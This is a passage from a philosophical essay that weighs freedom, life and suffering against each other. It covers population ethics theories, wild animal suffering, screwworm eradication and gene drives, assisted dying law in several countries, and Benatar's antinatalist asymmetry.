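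Mogensen does not claim the conclusion is true. He thinks its most serious drawback is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since at least one future life will almost certainly be terrible enough to reach the threshold. A defender can set the threshold so low that perhaps no life will ever reach it, or add that people may have reasons to preserve humanity that do not depend on which population is best.

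Some people find the conclusion plausible in its own right because of Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in filth and misery. A few citizens learn the truth and walk away, and many readers sympathise with them even though leaving does not help the child. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to a wrong done to her. He imagines a version in which she lives in a distant country and her misery does nothing to produce the city's happiness, but rescuing her would require destroying the city. In that case, he no longer feels that the city's happiness fails to justify letting her suffer. Mayerfeld reports that his intuition about a similar case survives such a change. World C is closer to Mogensen's version than to Le Guin's, unless the other 990 people are using the ten.

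Each premise is hard to reject. Without Transitivity, rankings of outcomes can form cycles, as they did with the book, an idea Mogensen cannot take seriously. Without Separability, the value of having a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which Parfit considered absurd.

Pluralists will probably want to reject Completeness, because they already think that some outcomes have no ranking, but this helps them less than they might hope. Without Completeness, the other premises still imply that some number of tortured lives cannot be made up for. Even if that number were ten billion, it would be only about one person in a billion billion, on an estimate Mogensen cites that puts the expected number of future people at 10^28. These remaining premises also imply that adding one tortured life along with any number of blissful ones is never "at least as good" as adding nobody.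 A pluralist can say that the two outcomes have no ranking, but not that the blissful lives make the addition worthwhile.

One can reject the fourth premise by accepting that enough lousy lives are worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Some philosophers see nothing repugnant in this, and classical utilitarians have to agree. One can also reject it by saying that neither group is worse, however many lousy lives there are. This means giving up Completeness and accepting that, if enough future lives would be tortured, it would not be worse for all sentient life to end now, even if everybody else would have a wonderful life.

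Rejecting the fifth premise means holding that some lives are so good that they make up for any number of lousy ones. Mogensen describes a theory with this result, lexical total utilitarianism. It represents each person's welfare as a pair (*a*, *b*), where *a* measures deep goods such as autonomy or meaning, and *b* measures trivial pleasures and pains. It adds up the pairs and compares the totals by *a*, using *b* only to break ties. Adding one person at (1, 0) and a billion people at (0, −1) gives (1, −1,000,000,000), which is better than adding nobody. If a tortured life has an *a* of −20, then 21 people at (1, 0) make up for it.

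This is the most natural solution for people who value freedom for its own sake, but it gives autonomy strict priority over trivial pain, and they may dislike that kind of priority when it is given to suffering. On the simplest version, a tiny gain in autonomy justifies any amount of trivial pain. The philosopher Jacob Nebel therefore proposes that only a large enough difference in *a* should override *b* completely. A billion people whose lives are not worth living may still object that their losses are trivial only when considered one at a time.

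### Counting options and ways of life

Anyone who puts autonomy into a formula, as lexical total utilitarians do, has to measure it. One approach is to compare the sets of options from which people can choose. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for ranking such sets by the freedom they offer:

- If two people each have only one option, neither has more freedom, whatever the options are.
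- Having two options gives more freedom than having only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these harmless-looking conditions reduce measuring freedom to counting options. Any two single-option sets tie, so {*a*} ties with {*c*}, and adding *b* to both shows that {*a*, *b*} ties with {*c*, *b*}. Likewise, {*b*} ties with {*d*}, and adding *c* to both shows that {*c*, *b*} ties with {*c*, *d*}. So {*a*, *b*} ties with {*c*, *d*}, and in the same way any two pairs tie. Repeating the argument shows that all sets of the same size tie, and by the second condition a larger set always offers more freedom.

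This is hard to believe. Someone who can travel to work by train or in a red car has more real choice than someone who can go in a red car or an otherwise identical blue one, yet the two would count as equally free because the third condition ignores how similar a new option is to the old ones. A prisoner who can choose among four methods of torture would have more freedom than a traveller with three holidays to choose from, because the first condition ignores whether an option is worth having. Raz's account of autonomy, which requires options that are both worthwhile and different, conflicts with both conditions.

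Ryan (2012), in *Freedom*, notes that rankings of this kind also ignore negative freedom, because they take the set of options as given. They treat a road closed by a landslide the same as one closed by a policeman. The result therefore shows that any better measure must break one of the three conditions, not that freedom is nothing but a number of options. It also gives a reason to be wary of formulas such as *f* − *ws*, because if *f* simply counted options, enough trivial ones, such as extra brands of jam, could outweigh agony.

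Variety raises a related problem. Gaballo and Savaglio (2013) measure diversity by the choices people actually make, and count one person's choice as more dissimilar the fewer others make the same one. If seven people out of ten become farmers, two become painters and one becomes a sailor, the sailor's choice is the most dissimilar. To compare whole groups, a common measure of the same general type is the chance that two picks at random will be different:

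diversity = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + ...),

where each *p* is the share of people living in one way. For the ten people it is 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. It would be 0 if all ten were farmers and 0.9 if all ten lived differently. Even World B could have the highest possible score, so this number measures variety and not freedom.

A theory of population could give weight to variety by making each extra life of the same kind add less value. Variable value theories already give additional good lives less value as a population grows. Suppose, in an invented version that rewards variety, that the first good life of a kind is worth 10 units and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. A thousand identical good lives are then worth just under 20 units, while a thousand different ones are worth 10,000. Applying the same discount to misery would be monstrous, because a thousand people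 suffering in the same way would count as hardly worse than two. The discount can therefore apply only to what is good, which makes the theory more suffering-focused than its proponents may intend.

A theory like this violates Separability, since the value of a new composer's life depends on whether similar composers have already lived, perhaps in ancient Egypt. That is less absurd when the aim is variety, because novelty always depends on what came before. But this violation does not defeat Mogensen's argument. If the number of good lives affects only the value of other good lives, the exchange of lousy lives for tortured ones that the proof requires is still possible.

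### Ranking the three worlds

These theorems prove that certain conditions cannot all hold for every possible set of preferences or populations, but they leave open the possibility that freedom, life and an absence of agony can exist together. If the prude and the lewd man cared only about their own choices, society could respect the liberty of both and still satisfy the Pareto principle. If the woman did not want a tattoo, respecting her choice would also avoid the pain. The conditions conflict only in some cases, and how often those cases occur is an empirical question.

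The three worlds are one such case. Suppose each person has 10 units of happiness in World B and 12 in World C, because people enjoy choosing for themselves. Each of the ten sufferers in World C also undergoes 100 units of agony. For lexical total utilitarianism, let the deep component be 1 for a freely chosen life, 0 for a managed one and −20 for a life with agony.

| Theory | Ranking, best first | Why |
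|---|---|---|
| Classical utilitarianism | C, B, A | The totals are 11,000, 10,000 and 0 |
| Average utilitarianism | C, B | The averages are 11 and 10, and an empty world has none |
| Weighted negative utilitarianism, *k* = 3 | B, C, A | The totals are 10,000, 9,000 and 0 |
| Lexical or threshold negative utilitarianism | B, A, C | Only C contains agony, and B contains happiness |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | A and B tied, then C | Happiness does not count |
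| Mogensen's conclusion | A above C, B not ranked | This holds only if the ten lives are terrible as a whole |
| Lexical total utilitarianism | C, B, A | The deep totals are 790, 0 and 0, and happiness puts B above A |
| Pluralism without a common scale | B above A, C a matter of judgement | C has both freedom and agony, though B could fall below A if being managed is an evil in itself |
| Rights as side constraints | None | Rights forbid forcing C to become A or B but do not rank the worlds |

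The table has no row for the view that freedom matters only because it reduces suffering, since that view ranks the worlds the same way as whichever theory of suffering it is based on. Different numbers would change some rows. For instance, if the agony were 400 units each, a classical utilitarian would rank World B first. But the fourth world, which has freedom without agony, ranks above World C on every theory in the table that ranks outcomes, and only strict negative utilitarians deny that it is better than World B.

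## Species diversity and the suffering of wild animals

Only people live in the three worlds. On Earth, wild animals vastly outnumber people, and protecting a variety of species usually means protecting the ways they feed and breed, many of which hurt individual animals. Conservationists sometimes rely on this harm. For example, some want to return wolves to places where they have died out, partly because frightened deer graze less, which lets trees recover. The philosopher Oscar Horta objects to such plans in *The ethics of the ecology of fear against the nonspeciesist paradigm* (2010). He argues that people should intervene in nature to reduce the harm animals suffer, and accepts that this aim conflicts with some basic environmental ideals.

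### Why most young animals die

In *Debunking the idyllic view of natural processes* (2010), Horta argues that people picture the wrong animals when they imagine life in the wild. They think of adult elephants or gazelles, but most animals are small and die very young. The reason is arithmetical. A standard equation for the growth of a population is

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*),

where *N* is the number of animals, *r* is how fast they would multiply with unlimited food and space, and *K* is the largest number their environment can support. Growth stops when *N* reaches *K*. From then on, each female leaves on average only two offspring that survive to breed. If she lays *E* eggs in her life, a share of 1 − 2/*E* must die first. An elephant with five calves loses 60 per cent of them on average. A bullfrog that lays a single clutch of 20,000 eggs loses 99.99 per cent.

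Biologists use "K-selection" to mean having few young and looking after them, and "r-selection" to mean having many young and giving them little or no care. Many species combine the two, but r-selection is common among fish and amphibians and usual among invertebrates, which are by far the most numerous animals. Many of the young die before they can feel anything. Horta is concerned with the rest, most of which starve or are eaten.

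His main example is the Atlantic cod in the Gulf of Maine, which weighed about 33,700 tons in total in 2007. He assumes that there are a million adults and that each lays 2 million eggs. One egg in ten becomes a young fish, there is a one-in-ten chance that young cod are sentient, and each suffers for ten seconds before it dies. The expected suffering each time the cod breed is then

1,000,000 × 2,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 200 billion seconds,

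or about 6,338 years. Since only females lay eggs, the result should be roughly half that. On the other hand, a stock of only a million fish implies an average weight of 33.7 kilograms, which Horta admits is too high.

Horta's example leaves out the adult cod, so it doesn't establish his conclusion that suffering outweighs happiness in nature even if the deaths are quick and the animals may not be sentient. If the cod breed once a year, a million adults live a million fish-years between breeding seasons. With the same one-in-ten chance of sentience, that is 100,000 expected years of experience, about 16 times the years of suffering in Horta's estimate. If adult cod mostly enjoy their lives, their enjoyment might be greater than the suffering of the young. But if each young fish suffered for an hour instead of ten seconds, the total suffering would rise to almost 2.3 million years, and the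 adults would have to be extremely happy to make up for it. The balance therefore depends on how long and how painful these deaths are, and both are very hard to measure. A 1995 model by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng implied that suffering must predominate in nature, but researchers later found an error in it, and the corrected version leaves the question open.

The chance of sentience is also a guess. Scientists paid little attention to animals' emotions while behaviourism dominated psychology (Veit 2025, *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*), though research has grown steadily in recent decades. In experiments published in 2003, trout with acid injected into their lips rocked from side to side and rubbed their mouths on gravel, and morphine reduced this behaviour. That is fairly good evidence that adult fish feel pain, but a newly hatched cod has a much simpler nervous system.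 In the 2024 New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a group of scientists and philosophers recognised "at least a realistic possibility" of consciousness in all vertebrates and in many invertebrates, including insects. This is much less than knowledge, but it matters a great deal when there are trillions of animals.

For people who give suffering strict priority, it is enough that many wild animals probably suffer terribly, whether or not happiness predominates.

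### Individuals, species and ecosystems

Horta's case for helping wild animals relies on a comparison with people. If humans were starving and changing an ecosystem would save them, hardly anyone would object that nature should take its course, and farmers have already transformed whole landscapes to feed people. Catia Faria argues similarly in *Animal Ethics in the Wild* (2022) that we shouldn't ignore an animal's suffering just because it is natural, since we help people who are ill or caught in a flood even though nobody caused their suffering. Both accept that an intervention must have a good chance of doing more good than harm.

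Few existing methods clearly pass that test. Horta suggests feeding animals in hard winters and treating their diseases. But in an r-selected species, extra food raises the carrying capacity (*K*), so more adults breed and more young die. Vaccination looks more promising. Governments already scatter rabies vaccine baits for foxes and raccoons, though mainly to protect people and their pets. For now, Horta puts most of his hope in research and debate.

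Some environmental philosophers accept Horta's picture of nature but reject his conclusion. In a 1984 essay, Mark Sagoff described the misery of wild animals as enormous and argued that anyone who took it as seriously as the misery of farm animals would have to want to remake the wilderness. He concluded that environmentalists and defenders of animals have different aims. J. Baird Callicott had gone further in 1980. Following the conservationist Aldo Leopold, he judged actions by their effect on the integrity, stability and beauty of the whole community of living things. On this view, a deer's pain is mainly information that helps the deer survive. Horta disagrees with both philosophers about value, so a better estimate of how much cod suffer would not resolve the disagreement.

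Horta replies that people who put ecosystems first almost never apply this principle to human beings. Humans do more damage to ecosystems than deer do, but few environmentalists would cull people. Callicott later answered that people also belong to families and societies, and that their duties to these usually come first. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that the good of the ecosystem does not always take priority, so Callicott needs another reason to let it override the agony of a deer.

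Someone can value species without accepting Callicott's early view. A species is the result of a unique history, and once it is gone nobody can fully restore it. Many people feel that the world would be poorer without tigers, even if other animals filled their ecological role. However, a species itself cannot feel anything, so someone who believes that only suffering matters can value it only for its effects on suffering. Animal Ethics, a charity that campaigns for wild animals, holds that animals matter because they can feel and suffer, not because they belong to a species or an ecosystem.

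The philosopher Jeff McMahan applied this disagreement to predators in his 2010 *New York Times* essay "The Meat Eaters". He thought that if people could gradually replace carnivorous species with plant-eating ones, without causing an ecological disaster that did more harm than predation does, they would have a reason to do so. The individual animals that would avoid a painful death have interests, but species do not, and he doubted that the way biologists happen to divide animals into species could make each one sacred. He did not recommend killing today's tigers, because the attempt might well be disastrous. Conservationists who object only because of that danger largely agree with McMahan. His disagreement about value is with those who would keep tigers even if replacing them were perfectly safe.

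### Who may intervene

People may have no right to intervene in the wild, even if doing so would reduce suffering. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, argue that wild animals have a collective right to live on their own territory without human rule. They accept that lions and gazelles don't form a friendly community, but in their view sovereignty serves to protect beings from invasion and colonisation, and all the animals on a coral reef need the reef, including those that eat one another. Under this right, people could not build new roads and mines in wild habitats, but they could still do small acts of kindness for individual animals, repair damage that humans have caused, and help against a plague that threatened a whole ecosystem.

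Donaldson and Kymlicka think ending predation is different because it would mean turning the wild into a zoo, with each species in a separate enclosure with its own food supply. In a 2013 reply to their work, Horta compared life in the wild to a humanitarian catastrophe or an "irretrievably failed" state, in which outsiders may step in. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that murder rates are almost a hundred times higher in some countries than in others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make Hondurans safer.

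The comparison with Honduras works well for an adult wolf, which can find food, avoid danger and live with a pack, but badly for a young cod that lives for a few days and has no way of life to lose. Donaldson and Kymlicka concede that many r-selected animals have little chance of a flourishing life, but argue that saving them would take away the freedom of countless others that do have such a chance. So they and Horta disagree partly about the facts, but mostly about authority and how much an animal's freedom counts. Donaldson and Kymlicka's objection is much weaker against an intervention that confines no animals.

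Ajantaival recommends caution even on a purely suffering-focused view. People depend on stable ecosystems for most of their long-term goals, and many love nature as it is. If suffering-focused activists tried to dismantle ecosystems against everyone else's wishes, the resulting conflict could make the future more ruthless and cause more suffering than the dismantling prevented. He therefore wants activists to look for widely acceptable ways to help animals within existing ecosystems. He also worries about people spreading wild animals to other planets, where new ecosystems could create more suffering. His caution is a judgement about what works, so it is compatible with Horta's claims about value and would change if most people came to share Horta's aims.

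### The New World screwworm

One intervention, against the New World screwworm, has had wide support for decades. This fly lays its eggs in the wounds and body openings of warm-blooded animals. The larvae hatch within hours and burrow into living flesh, and the resulting infections can be fatal. Reports from human patients suggest that such deaths are slow and painful.

Governments fight the fly by breeding it. Workers in a factory rear huge numbers of flies, sterilise them with radiation and release them from planes. A wild female mates only once, so if she mates with a sterile male she leaves no offspring. Suppose there are *N* wild males and as many wild females, fertile matings would multiply the population by five in each generation, and planes release *S* sterile males each time. If sterile and wild males compete equally well, the next generation has

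5*N* × *N*/(*N* + *S*)

males. The table shows what happens with two sizes of release.

| Generation | Wild males, 9 million sterile males released | Wild males, 3 million sterile males released |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| 3 | 132,000 | 1,840,000 |
| 4 | 9,500 | 3,490,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 9,390,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the method can eliminate a population quickly and why it fails with too few sterile flies. Here, the population falls only if sterile males outnumber wild ones by more than four to one.

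The United States declared the fly eradicated in 1966, but it came back. There were 473 cases in 1971 and nearly 100,000 the following year, according to KSL's *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*. The campaign later cleared Mexico and Central America and kept the fly out with a barrier of sterile flies in Panama. The fly broke through in 2023 and reached Texas in June 2026. By 29 November, the United States had confirmed 191 infested animals, 104 of them that month, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). Most were livestock or pets and two were elk, though people are much less likely to notice infested wild animals.

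Mexico had about 51,000 confirmed screwworm cases by early November, and plants there and in Panama were producing about 150 million sterile flies a week. Reuters' *How the US was left exposed to the flesh-eating screwworm* (2026) compares this with the 500 million a week that the 1960s campaign needed. A plant in Texas should start production in spring 2027, but some experts think it could take ten years to push the fly back to Panama.

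### What genetic suppression would add

Scientists have modified screwworms so that females die as larvae unless their food contains the antibiotic tetracycline. A factory can give its breeding stock tetracycline, then withhold it to raise only males for release. This saves money, and the males cannot waste matings on sterile females from the same factory. Males can also be sterilized with less radiation than females, which leaves them fitter. In July 2026 researchers were preparing to test a male-only strain called NovoFly outdoors in Panama, but according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Scientists Prepare to Release Plague of Flies*, they did not know whether the males would survive and mate in the wild.

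A stronger method is to release modified males without sterilising them. Their daughters die, but their sons survive and pass the trait to some of the next generation, so each release keeps killing females for a few generations before the trait fades. A gene drive would keep the trait from fading. A parent normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but a gene drive raises this to nearly all of them, so the trait can spread through a whole population from a small release. Maxwell Scott, who led the research on NovoFly, told Reason that eradication would take 40 times fewer males with a gene drive than with the traditional method (*Flesh-Eating Screwworms Are Back. Gene Drives Could Stop Them for Good*, 2026). Colossal Biosciences announced its own plan in June 2026. It believes a gene drive could clear an infested area within a year, according to Green Matters' *Engineering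 Execution* (2026), but it has an obvious interest in that claim, and nobody has shown that such a drive works in wild screwworms.

These methods make it possible to consider eliminating the species everywhere, including South America, where ordinary sterile flies would probably cost too much. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (*Science*, 2025), Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues considered whether that would be right. The group of nineteen, which included ethicists, ecologists and Scott, concluded that deliberate extinction might occasionally be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely". Most of them found the case against the screwworm compelling. The fly causes great suffering, research suggests it is not ecologically vital, and its removal from North and Central America had no known major environmental effects.

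They were more cautious about other species. Malaria kills more than half a million people a year, so the case against the mosquitoes that carry it is arguably even stronger. But people can eliminate the malaria parasite without eliminating the mosquitoes, so there is no need to decide whether the mosquitoes' extinction would be justified. Rats and mice threaten rare birds on islands, and a gene drive would be kinder than poison, but the group opposed using one if there was more than a negligible risk that it would wipe out the species worldwide.

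Kaebnick and colleagues also thought that people who would live with the results should usually have the main say about releasing modified animals. Deciding who should have a say is harder when the aim is full extinction, because people elsewhere also care about which species exist. A gene drive released in Texas might eventually spread to Brazil whether or not Brazilians wanted it.

In late 2026 governments were still trying to contain the fly, but public debate had already gone beyond containment. Reason quoted the *Science* article in support of gene drives and then recommended extinction for "all sorts of pests", including invasive rodents. The article does not support that recommendation. The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* stresses that the case for an extinction must be very powerful and that economic interest alone would not be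 enough.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's theory gives a less clear answer. Animal movement and illegal livestock trading helped the fly spread north, so pushing it back could count as repairing human damage. In South America, though, the fly is native and does not threaten to wipe out whole ecosystems. Still, eliminating it would not put any other animal in a zoo. Deer would live as they do now, but without the larvae, so I think respect for wild animals' freedom gives little reason to object.

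### From a parasite to predators

Someone may accept the screwworm's extinction without conceding that suffering can outweigh the value of a species. She might deny that a species has any value in itself to be outweighed. She might care mainly about ranchers' income, since the US Department of Agriculture estimates that the outbreak could cost the Texas economy $1.8 billion. Or she might want to protect other species, such as the endangered Key deer. A 2016 outbreak in Florida killed more than a hundred of them. Kaebnick and colleagues' definition of full extinction also allows people to keep some flies in captivity, which might preserve part of the species' value.

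But someone who thinks every species has value in itself, and supports eliminating this parasite because of the suffering it causes, can no longer give species diversity strict priority over preventing suffering. She still doesn't have to accept any particular view of how much suffering outweighs the value of a species. She can consistently think that a terrible parasite is not worth its victims' agony and that nearly every other species is worth a great deal of suffering.

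There are several reasons not to extend her judgement to tigers or wolves. Predators often have large effects on other species. When hunters removed sea otters from parts of the Pacific coast, sea urchins multiplied and ate the kelp forests that many animals needed. Removing a predator may also just change how its prey die. A deer that no wolf kills may starve in a hard winter, which can take much longer. This worry also applies to the screwworm, which may help to keep deer numbers down, but its larvae can eat an animal alive for days, whereas a wolf often kills within minutes. Predators such as wolves also have relatively few young, care for them and probably enjoy much of their lives, so their extinction would mean the loss of many good lives.

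A less respectable reason is that people admire tigers and find maggots disgusting. Kaebnick and colleagues worry that dislike of parasites, or a belief that some species are "lower" than others, may have influenced support for eradicating the screwworm. We can guard against this by asking whether the case for eradication would still hold if the fly were beautiful. I think it would, because it depends on what happens to the animals the fly infests. Tigers would likewise be much harder to defend if they ate their prey alive over several days, however beautiful they were.

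Most of these reasons depend on facts, and McMahan's example sets aside the ecological ones. If people could replace tigers with contented grazing animals without ecological harm, and the deer would not starve instead, someone who cares only about suffering would have to support the change, unless it provoked conflict of the kind Ajantaival fears. A pluralist could still oppose it because she values tigers, but she would have to accept that individual deer would suffer as a result.

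## Assisted dying, having children and genetic prevention of pain

Unlike a deer, a competent adult can consent to suffering or ask someone to end it, which makes some conflicts between freedom, life and relief from suffering easier to settle. But people also make choices for children who cannot consent, including whether to bring them into existence and, perhaps one day, how much pain they will be able to feel.

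### Three tests for assisted dying

Laws that let doctors help adults die normally require the patient's request, but they differ in what else a patient must show.

| Test | Example | What it puts first | Competent adults it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal prognosis | A defeated bill for England and Wales | Continued life | People with years of agony ahead |
| Unbearable suffering | Dutch law | Relief from suffering | People who want to die but are not suffering unbearably |
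| Competent request alone | A German court ruling | Autonomy | Nobody |

A bill for England and Wales would have let adults with less than six months to live apply for help to die, if two doctors and an expert panel approved. The House of Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 in September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.K. lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (2026). Members had backed an almost identical bill in 2025, but more than 1,200 amendments stopped it in the House of Lords, according to The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*. Scotland's parliament also voted down a bill in 2026.

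A prognosis test limits how much life anyone can lose by dying early, but it is a poor way to identify who could avoid the most suffering. If an illness causes 10 units of suffering a month, a patient with six months left can avoid 60 units and a patient with 20 years left can avoid 2,400, yet only the first qualifies. The test also relies on predictions that doctors find difficult. Zubir Ahmed, a cancer surgeon and member of parliament, told the Commons that when he judges whether somebody has six months to live, he is "as often wrong as I am right".

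The Dutch law on assisted dying, in force since 2002, does not require that the patient be expected to die within a set time. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and that there is no reasonable alternative. People with a mental illness can qualify, but a healthy woman of 90 who feels her life is complete cannot.

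Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further in 2020 when it struck down a ban on organised help with suicide and held that the right to choose one's own death does not depend on being ill. Nobody has to help, and the state may check that a decision is free, informed and lasting. The requirement that it be lasting matters a great deal, because the right also belongs to a healthy man of 25 whose despair after a divorce will probably fade.

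### Life, liberty and suffering in a Canadian court

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Carter v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2015) considered life, liberty and suffering together. Gloria Taylor, who had a fatal neurodegenerative disease, challenged the criminal ban on helping anyone to die. The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects "life, liberty and security of the person", and the Court found that the ban infringed all three:

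- Life, because some people killed themselves early, fearing that they would be unable to do so once their suffering became intolerable.
- Liberty, because people in Taylor's position could not make a fundamental decision about their own bodies and medical care.
- Security of the person, because the ban left them to endure intolerable suffering.

The first finding is surprising because it means that a ban on assisted dying shortened some lives. Some who argued against the ban wanted the Court to go further and read a right to die with dignity into the right to life. The Court declined, and dealt with autonomy and quality of life under the other two headings. But it also rejected the idea that people cannot waive their right to life, because that idea would create a "duty to live" and cast doubt on whether patients may refuse life-saving treatment.

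The Canadian government argued that the ban existed partly to preserve life. The Court replied that it would be hard to call any ban excessive if the aim were that broad. It defined the aim more narrowly, as protecting vulnerable people from pressure to kill themselves in a moment of weakness. A total ban served that aim, but it also applied to people who were not vulnerable, and the trial judge had found that doctors could tell who was vulnerable case by case.

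Because safeguards could protect the vulnerable, the Court did not have to weigh Taylor's losses against the ban's benefits to society. It also did not have to rank life, liberty and relief from suffering, since all three counted against the ban in her case. *Carter* is therefore less help when these values conflict, or when doctors cannot tell who is vulnerable.

Canada legalised assisted dying in 2016 and extended it in 2021 to people whose deaths are not reasonably foreseeable. In 2024, the latest year with official figures, 16,499 people died this way, about 5 per cent of all deaths. Nicole Ireland (2026), in *Medical assistance in dying has been legal for 10 years in Canada*, reports that only 732 of them were people whose deaths were not reasonably foreseeable. Such patients must wait at least 90 days after assessment. That year, assessors found 1,327 people ineligible, another 692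 people withdrew their requests, and 4,017 died before they could receive an assisted death. A rule requiring that patients be expected to die within six months would have excluded the 732 and probably some of the others, because Canadian law sets no fixed time limit for "reasonably foreseeable".

People whose only condition is a mental illness still cannot qualify for assisted dying in Canada. That exclusion will expire on 17 March 2027 unless Parliament acts, and a government bill, C-41, would make it permanent. The justice minister's reasons, reported in CityNews' *Liberals set to table bill restricting access to MAID* (2026), are that doctors disagree about whether some mental illnesses are irremediable and that people who cannot get treatment might ask to die instead. The House of Commons approved the bill at second reading in November 2026, by 225 votes to 89, according to the Western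 Standard's *Majority of MPs pass second reading of MAiD advance requests bill*.

Lisa Marr, a retired paramedic who has lived with mental illness for more than five decades and seen over 20 psychiatrists, wrote to the minister to object. CityNews' *'A stab in the back'* (2026) reports her account alongside the views of two doctors. Sanjeev Sockalingam, chief medical officer of a large psychiatric hospital, says it is very difficult to predict who will recover, even among patients who seemed resistant to treatment. Tim Holland, who provides assisted deaths, answers that doctors also disagree about when some cancers are incurable, and that they can make the judgement for both cancer and mental illness.

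The case for excluding Marr rests on doubt about whether her suffering will last, and nobody in this dispute claims that she suffers less than a cancer patient. Better evidence could therefore weaken the case. The reasoning in *Carter* does not automatically help her, because it relied on doctors being able to assess people individually. But a blanket exclusion treats someone who has tried treatments for decades like someone who became ill last year, even though there is surely more doubt about whether the second person's suffering will last.

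### When an extra option is a burden

Pattanaik and Xu's conditions for measuring freedom imply that a person with more options is always freer. The philosopher David Velleman argues that an extra option can make people worse off, even if nobody threatens or deceives them. According to an essay in The Conversation that summarises his reasoning, a dying woman who has no choice about staying alive does not need to justify it. Once she can legally choose an assisted death, staying alive also becomes a choice, and other people can ask her to explain it. She may ask herself what right she has to put her family through more weeks of stress, or to use scarce medical resources. She might prefer not to have the choice, but she cannot go back to never having had it.

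Safeguards against coercion do little about this, because there may be no relative urging her to die. If a doctor asks whether anyone is pressuring her, she will truthfully say no.

The essay replies that data from Belgium, the Netherlands and Oregon do not suggest that such pressure has detectably affected people's decisions. It adds that harm to a few people does not justify taking an option away from everyone, just as nobody bans medicine because some treatments make patients ill. The second point is better than the first. In Oregon's recent official reports, roughly four in ten of those who died under the law had mentioned being a burden on family or carers as a concern. Some of these concerns may have been minor, or may have been ones the patients would stand by after careful thought, but they are not evidence that the pressure is absent.

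Another reply to Velleman is that patients on ventilators already have the option he worries about. They can ask doctors to switch off the machine, and some may feel selfish for not asking. Few people would respond by forcing them to stay on it. It is better to make staying alive easier to choose, through good palliative care and help for families. The amount of pressure also depends on the society, so a country where old people depend on exhausted relatives has more reason to hesitate over assisted dying than one with generous care.

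### Benatar's asymmetry

Someone deciding whether to die can compare the life she has with the alternative. The South African philosopher David Benatar asks whether it is good to start a life at all. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a harm, at least for anyone who will suffer. His argument compares two outcomes for a possible person:

| | She exists | She never exists |
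|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad |

Benatar thinks that never existing is better than existing as far as pain is concerned, and that pleasure gives existence no real advantage, because a person who never exists is not deprived of anything. Since every real life contains some pain, he concludes that it would always have been better for the person never to have existed.

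His main evidence is that the asymmetry explains what many people already believe. They think it would be wrong to conceive a child who would live in agony, but not that anyone has a duty to conceive a happy one. They feel sorry for the suffering inhabitants of a distant country, but do not grieve for the happy people who might have lived on an empty island.

The main objection is that Benatar uses "good" in two senses. If it means good for someone, the absence of pain is not good for a person who never exists. If it means that the world is better, the absence of that person's pleasure makes the world worse. He can conclude that the absence of pain is good and the absence of pleasure is not bad only by switching between the two senses. Benatar answers that the absence of pain is good judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But those interests include pleasure,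 so by the same reasoning its absence should be bad.

He can still challenge his critics to explain the common beliefs differently. They could reply that a miserable child would have a complaint against her parents, whereas nobody can complain about never having been conceived. This explains the difference in duties without implying that every birth is a harm. Nor does everyone share the underlying judgement about value. In the survey by Caviola and colleagues, participants thought that adding an extremely happy person improved even an empty world.

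Benatar also has to explain why pleasure, which is good, is no advantage over an absence of pleasure that is merely not bad. He imagines two men, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill but could not recover quickly if he did. Sick's ability is good for him, yet Healthy is no worse off without it. Readers who accept tranquilism, the view that pleasure matters only because it removes discomfort, will find this comparison apt. Others will reply that quick recovery is valuable only as a remedy, while the pleasure of a good friendship is worth having for itself.

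Benatar's conclusion does not lead him to support killing, because he distinguishes a life worth starting from a life worth continuing and sets a much higher standard for the first. People who already exist usually have an interest in staying alive, so someone can regret having been born and still have good reason to live.

He also defends a legal right to have children. This may seem inconsistent, because if birth harms the child, the harm falls on somebody other than the parents, and Mill's harm principle does not protect their choice. One practical answer is that a ban would require governments to monitor people's sex lives and force abortions or sterilisations on those who disobeyed, and many births would happen in secret. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws in the twentieth century, and lawmakers defended some of these laws as a kindness to future generations.

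Another answer is that reasonable people disagree about whether birth is a harm, and that most of the supposed victims deny it. This answer also applies in cases where the practical objections don't. If a government could put a harmless contraceptive in the water supply, it would need no raids or operations, and the practical objections would largely disappear, much as they do when the doctor drugs the hermit's tea. Citizens could still object that officials had made one of the most important decisions of their lives for them, based on a disputed theory. Someone who thinks people have rights over their own bodies can object even if the theory is true. Häyry, who believes in a provisional duty not to have children, would also rely on persuasion.

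### Pearce's proposal and a woman who feels little pain

People who want children but want them to suffer less may prefer a third possibility. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposed using biotechnology to abolish suffering throughout the living world. He now often speaks of ending "involuntary" suffering, which would allow adults to choose some of it. He imagines people whose moods still rise and fall with events, but whose worst moments are better than the best moments of most people today. An argument with a friend would still feel worse than a reconciliation, and this difference would still guide how they behave.

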